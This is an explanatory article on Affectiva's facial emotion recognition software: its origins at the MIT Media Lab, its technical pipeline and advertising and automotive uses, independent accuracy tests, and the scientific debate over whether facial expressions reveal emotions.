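# Affectiva and emotion recognition AI: commercial face-reading and the scientific critique

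## How Affectiva began and how its software reads a face, 1995 to 2013

Affectiva was an American company that sold software for inferring people's emotions from video of their faces. Rana el Kaliouby and Rosalind Picard, two researchers at the MIT Media Lab, founded it in 2009. It sold the software first to advertisers and later to carmakers, and by its own account raised $53 million before the Swedish firm Smart Eye bought it in 2021. Affectiva matters because it built a business on the idea that a face shows what a person feels, which psychologists dispute. Emotion recognition software infers a person's emotional state from signals such as the face or voice. Judging it requires separate evidence for three claims: that the software can detect a facial movement, that the movement reveals an emotion, and that the result is good enough for a given use.

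### Affective computing and the coding of faces

Picard named the field of affective computing, which builds machines that can sense, respond to or simulate emotion, in a 1995 paper. The blog New Savanna (2019) treats that paper as the field's starting point. *Recognizing and Expressing Affect* (1997), a chapter in Picard's book *Affective Computing*, contrasts signs of emotion that anyone can see, such as a smile, with signs that only someone close by can notice, such as a clammy hand. Affectiva's first two products covered both kinds of sign, with one detecting smiles and the other, in effect, detecting clammy hands.

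The smile detector drew on the work of the psychologist Paul Ekman, who is associated with the basic emotion approach, the view that certain emotions each have a typical facial configuration shared across cultures. A facial configuration is a pattern of movements, such as a scowl, described without reference to what the person feels. In 1978 Ekman and Wallace Friesen published the Facial Action Coding System (FACS), which breaks visible facial behaviour into numbered movements called action units. AU 4 lowers the brows, AU 6 raises the cheeks and AU 12 pulls the corners of the lips upward.

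FACS assigns no emotion to any of these. Jay Turcot, who directed applied AI at the company, explained in Affectiva's *The Emotion Behind Facial Expressions* (2016) that a full set of FACS codes would in theory let someone build a puppet with exactly the same expression as the person coded. Friesen and Ekman set out the combinations of action units that they associated with each emotion in a separate, unpublished 1983 document, EMFACS. A researcher can therefore use FACS and reject the basic emotion approach entirely, but software that relies on EMFACS to output "joy" or "anger" depends on some version of that approach.

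### From autism research to a company

El Kaliouby came across Picard's book in 1998 while looking for a master's thesis topic in Cairo, according to PBS's *Can AI Learn to Understand Emotions?* She went on to a doctorate at Cambridge, where she began writing facial-coding software. She told MIT News that she had only about 100 expressions from photographs, most of them exaggerated, so a program trained on an extreme look of surprise missed mild surprise. This may help explain why Affectiva later sought huge numbers of ordinary faces.

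In 2006 she joined Picard at the Media Lab, where the two applied the software to autism research. An early prototype used camera glasses to analyse the face of the person opposite and sent its reading to the wearer's headset, for instance that the person was bored. The premise was that autistic people have trouble reading others. Picard later said in an interview, Chief Healthcare Executive's *Creating Intelligent Computing*, that she had been wrong to assume this of so many of them. One autistic woman had told her that the bigger problem was that nobody, Picard included, was reading the woman's stress. Communications of the ACM also reports that autistic people described stress building up before a meltdown and frustration at being unable to express it.

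Picard's group already built skin sensors, and companies were becoming interested in the face software. Urged by Frank Moss, then the Media Lab's director, the two researchers dropped the glasses, moved the software to the cloud and started a company. A biography of Picard in STAR Institute's *SPD Scientific Work Group Participants* dates the founding to April 2009 and lists her as chairman and chief scientist.

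The skin sensor became the Q Sensor, a wristband that measured movement, temperature and skin conductance, which rises when a person is aroused and sweats slightly. MIT Media Lab says it descended from three research devices, the galvactivator, the Handwave and the iCalm. Research Live's *Affectiva launches emotional measurement wristband* prices it at $2,000 and lists hospitals, universities and the marketing group Interpublic among the early users. Daily Research News Online's *Affectiva Keeps Watch on Consumer Emotions* (2011) said the device measured the physical component of excitement, stress, fear, engagement, boredom and relaxation.

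The signal cannot support everything on that list. The restaurant chain Boston Market hired consultants who had diners wear the band while they ate. MIT Technology Review's *Preventing Customers from Getting Stressed Out*, which reported the case, explained that skin conductance tracks arousal, which may be pleasant excitement or unpleasant stress. An analyst needs other information to tell the two apart. Reasoning from a bodily sign back to the feeling that supposedly caused it is called reverse inference, and reading emotions from faces raises the same problem.

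Affectiva stopped taking orders for its Q Sensor band on 30 April 2013, citing "strong and growing market demand" for its other product, Affdex, face-reading software for advertisers. Comstock reported the decision in *Mobile epilepsy sensors* (2013), an article on wearable devices for people with epilepsy. Picard's team had found by accident that changes in skin response could predict seizures, and Boston Children's Hospital and others had used the band in epilepsy studies. Comstock also noticed that Picard, who was on sabbatical and could not be reached, was no longer listed on the company's team page. She left Affectiva that year.

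### From pixels to an emotion label

To test a client's commercial with Affdex, Affectiva recruited people to watch it in front of their own webcams. The software scored each face moment by moment, combined all the viewers' scores and showed the client a curve on a dashboard. The clearest account of the scoring is in *AFFDEX SDK* (McDuff, Mahmoud and colleagues, 2016), a short paper on the kit that Affectiva offered to outside programmers.

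The program first runs the Viola-Jones detector, a fast method from 2001 that finds faces by scanning the image for simple patterns of light and dark, and puts a box around each face. Within the box it locates 34 landmarks, which are fixed points on features such as the eyes and mouth, and it discards the box if the confidence score for them is too low. Training tools like these requires people to mark the faces and landmarks in pictures, but not to label emotions.

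Next the program describes the skin texture around the landmarks using histograms of oriented gradients (HOG). It divides the region into small cells and records how strongly the brightness changes in each direction within each cell. The result is a long list of numbers that represents edges and creases. When the lip corners rise, the edges around the mouth tilt and the numbers change. The calculation is the same for every image, so nobody has to label anything at this step.

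A classifier then turns the numbers into a score from 0 to 100 for each facial action. For each action, the company trained a support vector machine, an algorithm that finds the boundary best separating two sets of examples. The examples were tens of thousands of images that human coders had marked as showing or lacking the action. The coders had FACS training, and at least three of them looked at each video, according to Affectiva. The 2016 kit covered fourteen actions: thirteen numbered action units and the smirk, which the paper defines as a lip-corner pull on one side only. Emotion Researcher's *Emotion Recognition ≠ Emotion Understanding* says such software mimics the skill of these experts, so a high score for AU 12 means, roughly, that a trained coder would have marked AU 12 as present.

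The steps so far measure only facial movement. In the last step, the program combines the action scores, building on EMFACS, into seven emotion scores, also from 0 to 100, for anger, disgust, fear, joy, sadness, surprise and contempt. This step assumes a link between face and feeling, but the method McDuff and colleagues describe does not check that link against what the filmed person felt. Affectiva does sometimes use human labels for emotion, but they come from onlookers. Emotion Researcher notes, for example, that the company used trained coders to mark images as showing disgust or not.

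The company also reports valence, a single number from -100 to 100 for how negative or positive the experience is. In the version of Affectiva's guide published by the research-software firm iMotions as *AI-Driven Emotion Recognition 101*, a smile and a cheek raise increase valence, while an inner brow raise, brow furrow, nose wrinkle, lip corner depressor, chin raise and lip press lower it. Scoring a brow furrow as negative takes considerable interpretation. El Kaliouby told MIT News that a furrowed brow may signal confusion or cognitive overload, and that advertisers sometimes want to confuse viewers before resolving the puzzle. A brow furrow would lower the valence score even if the viewer were concentrating on a clever advertisement.

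In a 2016 post, Affectiva recommended keeping the description of an expression separate from its interpretation, and acknowledged that proper interpretation requires the context in which the expression occurs. The same post presented Ekman's core expressions as universal and inborn. The emotion scores reflect the second view more than the first, because the software calculates them from the face alone.

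### The AM-FED dataset

Affectiva and MIT released some of their data in 2013, which lets outsiders see what the labels looked like. *Affectiva-MIT Facial Expression Dataset (AM-FED)*, by McDuff, El Kaliouby and colleagues, describes a website where visitors chose to watch one or more of three Super Bowl commercials, for Doritos, Google and Volkswagen, while their webcams filmed them. The browser sent the video to a server at 14 frames a second and a resolution of 320 by 240 pixels. The recordings were attractive because lighting, distance and head position varied a great deal, whereas most earlier collections came from laboratories and many contained posed expressions.

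The site gathered 6,729 videos from 5,268 people. The researchers kept the 3,268 videos in which the tracker found a face in at least 90% of frames. Viewers agreed to public release for 489 of the videos, and coders labelled 242 of those, a total of 168,359 frames.

At least three coders, from a pool of 16 with FACS training, checked each video frame by frame for ten symmetrical action units, four one-sided ones and two head movements. They marked smiles separately from AU 12 because lip corners can also rise in a grimace. That is sensible, though it requires a little judgement about meaning in a task that is supposed to be pure description.

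To measure agreement the researchers used the Spearman-Brown formula,

$$R = \frac{Np}{1 + (N-1)p}$$

where $p$ is the average correlation between pairs of coders and $N$ is the number of coders. $R$ estimates how reliable the pooled labels are, and it is higher than $p$ because some of the individual errors cancel out. Smiles came out best at 0.78, followed by AU 4 at 0.72. With three coders, an $R$ of 0.78 corresponds to a pairwise correlation of only about 0.54, so even on smiles two trained people differed fairly often about exactly which frames counted.

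The commercials were meant to be funny, so the AM-FED data are skewed toward smiles. Coders found smiles in 37,623 frames, but lowered brows in 2,274, a wrinkled nose in three and lip corners pulled down in one. Scores for emotions such as disgust, anger and sadness depend on these rarer movements, so AM-FED is good for testing smile detectors but poor for testing detectors of unpleasant emotions.

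After each commercial, viewers could answer three questions: whether they liked it, whether they had seen it before and whether they would watch it again. The public videos came with between 194 and 234 answers to each question. None of the questions was about what the viewer had felt, so the data can show whether people who smile at an advertisement also say they like it (the basis of Affectiva's advertising research), but not whether a smile meant joy.

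McDuff and colleagues also tested three detectors on the frames, using HOG features and support vector machines they had trained on other web videos. They report the area under the ROC curve, which is the chance that a frame with the movement scores higher than a frame without it; 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The detectors scored 0.90 for smiles, 0.72 for outer brow raises (AU 2) and 0.70 for brow lowering. The test was somewhat easier than real use because it left out frames in which some coders, but no more than half, had seen the movement.

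For example, one frame from such a session might show a woman smiling at the Volkswagen commercial (the scores here are invented). The program boxes her face, places the landmarks and computes the HOG numbers around her mouth. The classifier for AU 12 returns 92, the one for parted lips 60 and the one for the brow lowerer 3. The program then gives a joy score of about 90. Other toolkits, such as the one from AiCure, define happiness as AU 6 plus AU 12, but the 2016 kit did not list AU 6 among its fourteen actions, so its joy score presumably rested mostly on the mouth. The woman may be delighted, but the program would compute the same score from the same pixels if she were smiling because she knew the camera was on, or at someone who had just walked into the room.

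### The move to deep learning

Affectiva later replaced most of this machinery with neural networks. *AFFDEX 2.0* (Bishay, Preston and colleagues, 2022) describes the newer version.

| Step | 2016 version | 2022 version |
|---|---|---|
| Find the face | Viola-Jones detector | Neural network trained on about 20,000 images |
| Locate landmarks | 34 points | 4 points: outer eye corners, nose tip, chin |
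| Extract features | HOG, a fixed recipe | Learned from the pixels during training |
| Score movements | Support vector machines, 14 actions | Two convolutional networks, 20 actions |
| Score emotions | Combinations based on EMFACS | Weighted sum with weights from EMFACS |

The networks learned from 40,900 videos of people in more than 90 countries watching commercials, again labeled by FACS coders. Detection of facial movements improved, with the average area under the curve on a common test set rising from 0.84 to 0.88. In an earlier version of the paper, Bishay and colleagues tuned each detector to a false-positive rate of 2%, which can still produce many errors when a movement is rare. If the brow lowerer appeared as rarely as it did in AM-FED, there would be around 3,300 false detections and at most 2,274 true ones. Such errors matter far less to an advertiser averaging over hundreds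 of viewers than to someone judging a single face.

The method for scoring emotions barely changed. Each emotion score is a normalised weighted sum of the 20 movement scores, $E \propto w_1a_1 + w_2a_2 + \dots + w_{20}a_{20}$. For anger, the weights are positive for the brow furrow, the lip corner depressor and the lip press, and negative for movements that rarely occur with them, such as a smile or raised brows. On AffWild2, a public set of videos labelled by emotion, the system had an F1 score of 0.36, where 1 is perfect. This was the best result among the methods compared, but Bishay and colleagues had left out conversational clips and those labelled "other", for which they had not tuned the system. Smart Eye (2025) still offers the product, now with more than 20 expression classifiers and nine emotional states, and says that its networks analyse the face "at a pixel level".

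## Advertising tests, cars and measured accuracy, 2011 to 2018

Affectiva began selling Affdex to advertisers in about 2011, often through market research firms such as Kantar Millward Brown. These firms recruited viewers from paid panels, obtained their consent to be filmed and sometimes also surveyed them. The client received an averaged, second-by-second curve for each expression, such as smiles or disgust. Gabi Zijderveld, Affectiva's chief marketing officer, said in MIT Technology Review's *When our devices can read our emotions* (2019) that such results could guide decisions about an advertisement's content, placement and budget.

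De La Cruz (2017), in *How Affectiva's Rana el Kaliouby Is Engineering Emotional Intelligence*, names CBS, Kellogg and Mars as clients and puts the company's database in June 2017 at 4.8 million faces from 75 countries. By February 2019, according to Zijderveld, it had 7.6 million faces from 87 countries. The company had tested more than 40,000 advertisements, and about a quarter of the Fortune Global 500 used its software. These figures come from Affectiva itself and are better evidence of commercial success than of accuracy. Human coders had labelled only a small part of the collection, about 27,000 videos according to *Measuring facial mimicry*, which compared Affdex with electrical recordings from facial muscles.

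Zijderveld said that Affectiva always asked people's permission before collecting data on their faces. The company therefore would not sell its software for security or surveillance where people could not opt in, and it had turned down such business.

### Predicting how well an advertisement will do

Zijderveld also said that emotion data could help predict purchase intent, sales and whether an advertisement would go viral. *Predicting Ad Liking and Purchase Intent* (2015), by McDuff, El Kaliouby and colleagues, tested part of that claim. The researchers showed 170 commercials to 1,223 people in France, Germany, Britain and the United States. Each person watched ten, which produced 12,230 recordings and an average of 72 viewers per commercial. The software found a face in 3.7 million of the 4.8 million frames.

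The study was not independent of Affectiva. El Kaliouby was then the company's chief technology officer, Picard was its other co-founder, and Affectiva supplied the software. Mars helped fund the work, and most of the commercials were for pet care, confectionery and food, Mars's main businesses.

Three days before the viewing, participants rated how likely they were to buy various brands, on a scale from 1 to 5. They rated how much they liked each commercial right after watching it, and at the end they answered the purchase question again. The study measured purchase intent as the change between the two purchase ratings.

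In 83% of the frames with a face, the software detected no raised eyebrows, smile, disgust or other positive or negative expression, and in almost half of the recordings it detected none at any point. A pattern appeared only when McDuff and colleagues averaged the responses of each commercial's viewers. They reduced the averaged curves for eyebrow raises, smiles, disgust and valence to 16 numbers, the mean, maximum, minimum and overall slope of each curve. A support vector machine used these numbers to predict whether the average liking for that commercial was above or below the median, and a second model did the same for purchase intent. Because both models make predictions about a commercial, they cannot predict whether a particular viewer liked it.

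To test the models, the researchers trained them on all the commercials except one, predicted the result for the one they had left out, and repeated this for every commercial. They ran each test with and without two pieces of context, the product category and the country. They also ran it separately on the 75 or so commercials that were meant to be amusing. The results, as areas under the ROC curve, were:

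| Prediction | All ads, face only | All ads, face and context | Amusing ads, face only | Amusing ads, face and context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liking | 0.78 | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| Change in purchase intent | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.65 | 0.78 |

An area of 0.85 means that a commercial from the better-liked half gets a higher score than one from the other half 85% of the time. This differs from accuracy, the share of commercials put in the correct half, which was about 76% for the liking model.

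The study's abstract gives the best of four results for each measure, 0.85 for liking and 0.78 for purchase intent. The four results for liking were similar, but those for purchase intent varied much more, and faces alone gave only 0.65 for amusing commercials. Each person watched ten commercials, so the training and test data had some viewers in common. When the researchers removed this overlap by leaving out ten commercials at a time, the areas fell to 0.82 for liking and 0.68 for purchase intent.

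Purchase intent was harder to predict, which makes sense because people can enjoy a funny commercial without wanting the product. Across these commercials, the correlation between liking and change in purchase intent was only 0.07. Timing also seemed to matter. In the examples that McDuff and colleagues plotted, commercials that raised purchase intent tended to show the brand just before the peak in smiling.

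Both models predicted survey answers. The study did not measure sales, although it mentions earlier preliminary work that did. Nobody asked the viewers what emotion they felt. The study is good evidence that averaged facial movements can help an advertiser guess which commercials people will say they like, but not that the software reads emotions.

The sample was also limited, because only 23.5% of the people who started the survey had a working webcam and were willing to be filmed. Of the participants, 29% reported behaving at least a little differently because they were in a study, although Zijderveld said that viewers quickly forget the camera.

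### Coding faces outside the laboratory

When results are not averaged over many viewers, they depend on how often the software reads a single face correctly. *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* (Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues, 2019), a major review of the science of facial expressions, reports that automated coding agrees with expert FACS coders more than 90% of the time under ideal laboratory conditions, where faces are posed, well lit, unobstructed and seen from the front. On everyday images, accuracy dropped below 83%, and F1, another measure, was below 0.65.

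The lower figures come from a 2017 competition described in *EmotioNet Challenge* (Benitez-Quiroz, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2017). Entrants could train their programs on 950,000 images, which an earlier algorithm had labelled with about 81% accuracy. The programs then had to detect eleven action units in unseen images coded by human experts. Thirty-eight groups registered, but only five submissions arrived in time, four of them for the action-unit task and none from Affectiva. Barrett and colleagues incorrectly describe the competition as a test of 38 algorithms. The winner had an accuracy of 82.2% and an F1 score of 0.64.

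Accuracy is the share of all answers that are correct, and it can be misleading when a movement is rare. F1 combines precision $P$, the share of the program's detections that are real, with recall $R$, the share of real movements that it detects:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

If 50 of 1,000 images show a lowered brow, a program that never reports one is 95% accurate but useless, and its F1 is 0. A program that finds 30 of the 50 and raises 20 false alarms is 96% accurate, with an F1 of 0.6. Similarly, in the competition, AlexNet, a standard neural network that the organisers ran for comparison, had an accuracy of 82.8%, slightly higher than the winner's, but an F1 of only 0.39.

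In a second task, programs had to sort faces into 16 emotion categories. The best entry was 94.1% accurate, but its F1 was 0.255. Benitez-Quiroz and colleagues had defined each category as a set of action units, with "happy" meaning AU 12 plus AU 25 (parted lips). The programs were therefore having trouble detecting combinations of movements, and the task did not test whether the people in the pictures felt happy. Small obstructions and low resolution made little difference to the results, but the programs generally did much worse as faces turned further from the camera.

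### Independent tests of Affdex

Affectiva did not publish exactly how its algorithm worked, so outside researchers could only give it faces and check its output. In 2018 Stöckli, Schulte-Mecklenbeck and colleagues tested Affdex and its rival FACET, both of which iMotions had offered to researchers, in *Facial Expression Analysis with AFFDEX and FACET*. They first used 600 photographs of people posing standard expressions. Affdex gave the intended emotion the highest score in 73% of them, and FACET did so in 97%. Affdex recognised happiness well but usually mistook fear for surprise, and it recognised no fearful faces in two of the three photograph collections. By then iMotions sold only Affdex to new customers, because Apple had bought FACET's developer.

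The researchers then filmed 110 students imitating posed expressions. Affdex identified 55% of the imitations correctly and FACET 63%. Affdex recognised 91% of the happy imitations but 1% of the fearful ones.

To test spontaneous reactions, Stöckli and colleagues showed the same students three pleasant pictures, such as puppies, and three unpleasant ones, such as a cow bleeding to death. This time the software only had to classify each reaction as positive or negative. Affdex was right 57% of the time and FACET 67%, while calling every reaction negative would have scored 50%. Affdex classed nearly everything as negative, so it was right about 97% of the reactions to unpleasant pictures but only 17% of the reactions to pleasant ones. The scoring rule may have contributed, since a reaction counted as positive only if happiness scored higher than each of five negative emotions. The researchers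 also had to assume that a pleasant picture made the student feel good and that the feeling showed on the face.

In *A performance comparison of eight commercially available automatic classifiers*, Dupré, Krumhuber and colleagues (2020) tested eight systems on 467 videos of posed expressions and 470 videos of spontaneous ones, filmed while students watched film and television clips. Across both sets, the systems identified between 48% and 62% of the emotions. Affdex came sixth with 50%, while the 14 human observers identified 72%. The two best systems came close to the humans on posed expressions, but most systems did worse on spontaneous ones.

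For the spontaneous videos, the correct answer was the emotion that the database's creators had judged each video to show, so the humans' lead partly reflects agreement between two groups of observers. The spontaneous set was also unbalanced, with 196 videos of happiness and three of anger. A program that always answered "happiness" would have scored 42% on that set and 29% overall. Affdex clearly beat the 29% overall, but a system that is wrong about half the time is a poor basis for a decision about one person. Dupré and colleagues tested a version that used the HOG method, so their result does not directly apply to the neural networks that replaced it.

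### Training data and newer models

One common explanation for the gap is that developers train their software on posed expressions. Large collections of web images were supposed to help. In *Auditing Facial Emotion Recognition Datasets for Posed Expressions and Racial Bias*, Khan and Stinson (2025) checked about 380 images from each of two popular collections. They judged 46.5% of the AffectNet sample and 35.3% of the RAF-DB sample to be posed. The estimates are rough because the researchers had to rely on clues such as a recognisable actor, a plain studio background or a smile without raised cheeks. People can also raise their cheeks on purpose, so some posed smiles may have passed as spontaneous.

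Khan and Stinson also ran two leading models, one trained on each collection, on a set of faces with more balanced racial labels. Among the faces that the models labelled as showing a negative emotion, 23% of those seen as white were smiling, compared with 33% of those seen as Black and 38% of those seen as Southeast Asian. For faces seen as Latino or Middle Eastern, the difference from white faces was not statistically significant. Only 4% of the images in the training samples showed people with the darkest skin tones. Neither model was Affectiva's, but the result is a reason to be cautious about the earlier tests of Affdex too. Stöckli and colleagues used only white faces, partly because such software seemed to work best on them.

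A model can also learn patterns specific to the collection it trained on. Jamróz, Wysocka and Garbat (2026), in *Weaknesses of Facial Emotion Recognition Systems*, trained three specialised neural networks on each of three collections and tested them on all three. On each collection, a network was most accurate when it had trained on that same collection. The strongest network, POSTER++, was 92% accurate on RAF-DB after training on it, but only 49% accurate on AffectNet after the same training. Another network, DAN, fell from 76% on RAF-DB to 37% on the third collection, ExpW. The networks were also more accurate on happy faces than on rarer categories such as fear and disgust, a difference that overall accuracy tends to hide.

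Jamróz and colleagues blamed much of the problem on the labels, since each collection's creators had their own idea of what a sad or fearful face looks like. More images and better networks might help a program match such labels more closely, but they would not show what the people in the photographs felt, because nobody recorded that when the pictures were taken.

### The move into cars

In 2018 Affectiva launched Automotive AI, a version of its software for cameras inside cars. Zijderveld told MIT Technology Review that it could detect drivers' emotions as well as "complex cognitive states" such as drowsiness and distraction. Zijderveld acknowledged that these states are not technically emotions. The product therefore combined emotion recognition with driver monitoring, which covers a driver's gaze, attention and drowsiness and need not involve emotion.

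Carmakers were interested mainly because drowsy and distracted drivers cause fatal accidents. Partial automation was another reason. In the 2017 talk that De La Cruz reported on, El Kaliouby, by then chief executive, said that a semi-autonomous car sometimes has to hand control back to the driver, so it must detect whether the driver is awake and paying attention or watching a film. She also imagined cars that would adjust the lighting and music to suit the people inside.

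The advertising database was only a starting point for this work because it showed people watching commercials at home, not drowsy drivers. Zijderveld pointed out that Affectiva could not reasonably keep volunteers awake for 48 hours and then have them drive. Instead, the company searched its existing recordings for natural examples of drowsiness and ran studies with shift workers who drove home at night. It also had to train the software for new camera angles and for the near-infrared cameras that cars use in the dark.

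Reading faces in a car is also harder than in an advertising test because there is only one driver, so the software's errors cannot be averaged out. Drivers also turn their heads constantly, the condition that caused the most trouble in the EmotioNet competition. But drowsiness and distraction are easier to check than joy or anger, because an engineer can compare the software's output with where the driver was looking or whether the driver's eyes had closed. Zijderveld gave no error rates for either kind of detection, but said that a car that sounded an alarm at every minor lapse might infuriate the driver and make the driving more dangerous.

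## The 2019 review of facial expressions and the replies to it

The tests of Affdex mostly compared its output with a pose or an onlooker's judgement, so they could not show whether a facial movement reveals an emotion. Psychologists have studied that question for almost a century, and *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* is the broadest survey of their results. Its five authors are the psychologists Lisa Feldman Barrett and Seth Pollak, the neuroscientist Ralph Adolphs, and the computing researchers Stacy Marsella and Aleix Martinez. Martinez had helped to run the EmotioNet competition. Adolphs and Pollak had published studies that treated posed scowls and gasps as the expressions of anger and fear, and the five cite those studies among their examples of the practice they criticise.

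Barrett and colleagues covered anger, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness and surprise, which researchers have studied far more than any other emotions. They asked whether each has a facial configuration regular and distinctive enough for an observer to read the emotion from the face. They call the belief that observers can do this the common view, and they name Affectiva and Microsoft among the companies that claim to do it.

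Barrett and colleagues concluded that people do scowl when angry, smile when happy and so on more often than chance would predict, but that these expressions do not appear reliably or specifically enough across situations, people and cultures to diagnose an emotion. They think facial movements have meaning, but that it depends heavily on the situation and often has nothing to do with emotion.

### Four conditions for reading an emotion from a face

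To infer anger from a scowl is a reverse inference, and Barrett and colleagues set four conditions for it.

| Condition | Question for scowls and anger | Evidence on spontaneous expressions |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability | How often do angry people scowl? | Weak |
| Specificity | How rarely do people scowl when they are not angry? | Mostly unknown |
| Generalizability | Does the pattern hold in other studies, settings and cultures? | Limited, and absent for remote cultures |
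| Validity | Was the person really angry? | Almost never tested |

For the first two conditions, "Emotional Expressions Reconsidered" counts rates of 70% to 90% as strong evidence, 40% to 69% as moderate and 20% to 39% as weak. It takes these thresholds largely from a 1999 paper by Jonathan Haidt and Dacher Keltner. Keltner is a prominent defender of the basic emotion approach, so the thresholds did not come from its opponents. But they came from research on how people label faces, and applying them to how people move their faces is a judgement call.

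Validity is the hardest condition to meet because no instrument can confirm that someone is angry. Skin conductance may rise, fall or stay the same during anger, and patterns of brain activity that distinguish emotions in one study have not been found again in the next. Most researchers therefore ask people how they feel, or assume that an event produced the intended emotion. In a 1983 experiment, researchers gave babies a cookie, took it away and interpreted the resulting scowl as anger. Members of the same team later decided that such scowls showed distress more generally.

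This problem also weakens the case against the common view. If people report their feelings inaccurately, the measured link between face and feeling will be weaker than the real one. But this does not help companies that sell emotion scores, since they have no more accurate record of people's feelings to train their software on.

### What faces do during emotional episodes

The main evidence on reliability is a meta-analysis, or statistical summary of studies, by the psychologists Juan Durán and José-Miguel Fernández-Dols. The version that Barrett and colleagues cite covers 76 studies and 4,487 people. On average, the expected facial configuration appeared in 22% of emotional episodes, with averages for single emotions from 11% to 35%. Where researchers had measured intensity, the average correlation between the configuration and the emotion was 0.31, ranging from 0.06 to 0.45. An earlier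 manuscript by Barrett and colleagues gave averages of 19% and 0.32, from 47 studies and 3,599 people.

The finished analysis, *Do Emotions Result in their Predicted Facial Expressions?* (Durán and Fernández-Dols, 2021), found that the full expected facial configurations accompanied emotions at an average rate of only 0.13, which rose to 0.23 when partial configurations were included. The second figure is the fairer one to apply to Affdex, which adds up whatever movements it finds and does not require the full set. The average correlation was 0.30, so the strength of the expected configuration accounts for about 9% of the variation in the strength of the reported emotion.

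Winning athletes are a useful test case because they have an obvious reason to be happy. Two field studies that Barrett and colleagues describe looked for Duchenne smiles in judo fighters who had just won. A Duchenne smile combines raised lip corners (AU 12) with raised cheeks (AU 6), and many psychologists have taken it as a sign of genuine happiness. Only 8 of 55 winners showed one in the first study and 25 of 119 in the second. All eight in the first study were interacting with someone at the time. Interaction with the audience predicted these smiles better than the fighters' own reports of how happy they felt.

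The judo studies suggest that a smile is partly a message to other people. They do not prove that happy people rarely smile, because the winners may have been exhausted or relieved as well as happy. The social role of smiling matters for Affectiva's advertising tests, in which most viewers presumably sat alone in front of a webcam, and for cars, where the driver may be alone.

Posed expressions fit the common view much better than spontaneous ones. In one study, students in Canada and Gabon practised in front of a mirror and then posed each emotion so that their friends would understand it. In another, students in China, India, Japan, Korea and the United States heard short stories, such as one about an insult, and posed their reactions. Barrett and colleagues found moderate to strong agreement with the expected configurations for anger, fear and surprise, and weaker agreement for happiness,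 disgust and sadness.

Posing may use a different system of communication, since some evidence suggests that different brain circuits control deliberate and involuntary movements. Or people may pose stereotypes they have learned from cartoons, emojis and classroom posters. Either way, a high score on posed photographs, such as Affdex's 73% in the tests by Stöckli and colleagues, is weak evidence that the software will recognise an emotion someone feels.

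### Remote cultures and the choice of words

If evolution gave each emotion its own facial signal, people with little exposure to Western films and photographs should produce the same signals. Barrett and colleagues found no study that had systematically measured spontaneous facial movements during emotion in a small, remote society. The closest evidence comes from posed expressions. Ekman asked Fore people in Papua New Guinea to show how their faces would look in various stories, then showed videos of nine of them to 34 American students. Choosing from six words, the students picked the intended emotion 73% of the time for happiness, 68% for sadness, 51% for anger, 46% for disgust, 27% for surprise and 18% for fear. Guessing would have been right about 17% of the time.

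Giving people a short list of words to choose from, a method called forced choice, tends to inflate agreement. It rules out answers such as "concentrating", lets viewers eliminate options that obviously do not fit, and suggests what to look for. Suppose 100 people see a scowling face and, in their own words, 45 would call it angry, 30 concentrating and 25 confused (invented numbers). If they have to choose from the six standard emotions, most of the other 55 will probably pick anger too, and the experimenter may record agreement of around 90%.

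In experiments with adults in developed countries, Barrett and colleagues rate agreement as moderate to strong when people choose an emotion from a list, but only weak to moderate when they supply their own words. The 2016 version of Affdex was also limited to a fixed list. It could give low scores to all seven of its emotions, but it had no score for concentration.

Other researchers later showed Ekman's photographs of Fore people to Trobriand Islanders, who also live in Papua New Guinea. Ekman had assigned an emotion to each photograph based on what he knew of the situation. The islanders' answers matched his labels no more often than chance, whether they used their own words or chose from nine labels. In a separate study, islanders interpreted the wide-eyed, gasping face, supposedly the expression of fear, as a threat. *Emotion Perception in Hadza Hunter-Gatherers*, which reports two studies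 in northern Tanzania, also found little evidence that people everywhere see the same emotions in faces.

These experiments tested how people interpret faces, so they are strong evidence against the claim that everyone recognises the same expressions, but much weaker evidence against the claim that everyone produces them. For example, a Trobriand Islander who reads a stranger's gasp as a threat might well gasp when afraid.

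### How much a scowl reveals about anger

A user of emotion recognition software sees a scowl and wants to know the probability of anger. Bayes' rule gives it:

$$P(\text{anger} \mid \text{scowl}) = \frac{P(\text{scowl} \mid \text{anger})\,P(\text{anger})}{P(\text{scowl} \mid \text{anger})\,P(\text{anger}) + P(\text{scowl} \mid \text{no anger})\,P(\text{no anger})}$$

InternetUA's *Від усмішки Мони Лізи до судових вироків* (2026), a Ukrainian article about Barrett's latest work, gives 35% for reliability, the first term, among people in Western studies. This equals the top of the range for single emotions and is higher than the 22% average because that average covers all six emotions.

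Suppose also that a person is angry 5% of the time and scowls in 5% of the moments when they are not angry. Out of 10,000 moments, the person is angry in 500 and scowls in 175 of those. In the other 9,500 moments, the person scowls 475 times. Of the 650 scowls, 175, or about 27%, occur when the person is angry. If the person scowled in 1% of the moments when they were not angry, the share would rise to about 65%.

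Higher reliability would help less than one might expect. If this person scowled every time they were angry, but still scowled in 5% of other moments, a scowl would indicate anger only 51% of the time. Knowing the situation can help more. In a heated argument where the person is angry half the time, a scowl would indicate anger about 88% of the time, even at the original rates of 35% and 5%. Software that looks only at the face cannot identify the situation.

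The 5% and 1% are assumptions, and there is little research to replace them with. Most studies do not report the false-positive rate, which is how often a configuration appears without the matching emotion, so Barrett and colleagues could not calculate overall specificity. The example also assumes that the software detects scowls perfectly. False detections would lower all of these probabilities.

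### Replies from defenders of emotional expressions

The review appeared with an accompanying article by Alan Cowen, Disa Sauter, Jessica Tracy and Keltner, psychologists who take a more favourable view of what expressions reveal. Elsewhere, Keltner mainly argues that the theory is no longer limited to six fixed faces. In *Debate*, Keltner, Cordaro and colleagues accept that some emotions have no distinct facial expression. They point out that people also express emotion through gaze, voice, head movements, posture and touch, and that these signals unfold over time. Keltner and others have proposed more than 20 such expressions, including ones for awe, pride and embarrassment. If they are right, a study that checks for six facial configurations will miss much of what people express, and its results are likely to be weak.

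This is a good defence of the idea that emotions have recognisable expressions, but it does little to defend Affdex. If much of the information is in the voice, the body and the timing, software that calculates anger from a single face misses it. Barrett and colleagues also object that researchers who accept variation in principle still tend to test one typical facial configuration for each emotion. They add that they found no reason to soften their conclusion in the smaller literature on other emotions.

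Cowen, Keltner and others provided evidence on a much larger scale in a 2021 study that used machine learning to analyse millions of online videos. Bownds (2020), a blogger who quotes the study, reports that 16 patterns of facial movement were associated with particular contexts, such as weddings, fireworks and sporting competitions. 70% of the variation in these associations was shared across 12 world regions, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that expressions are arbitrary local customs.

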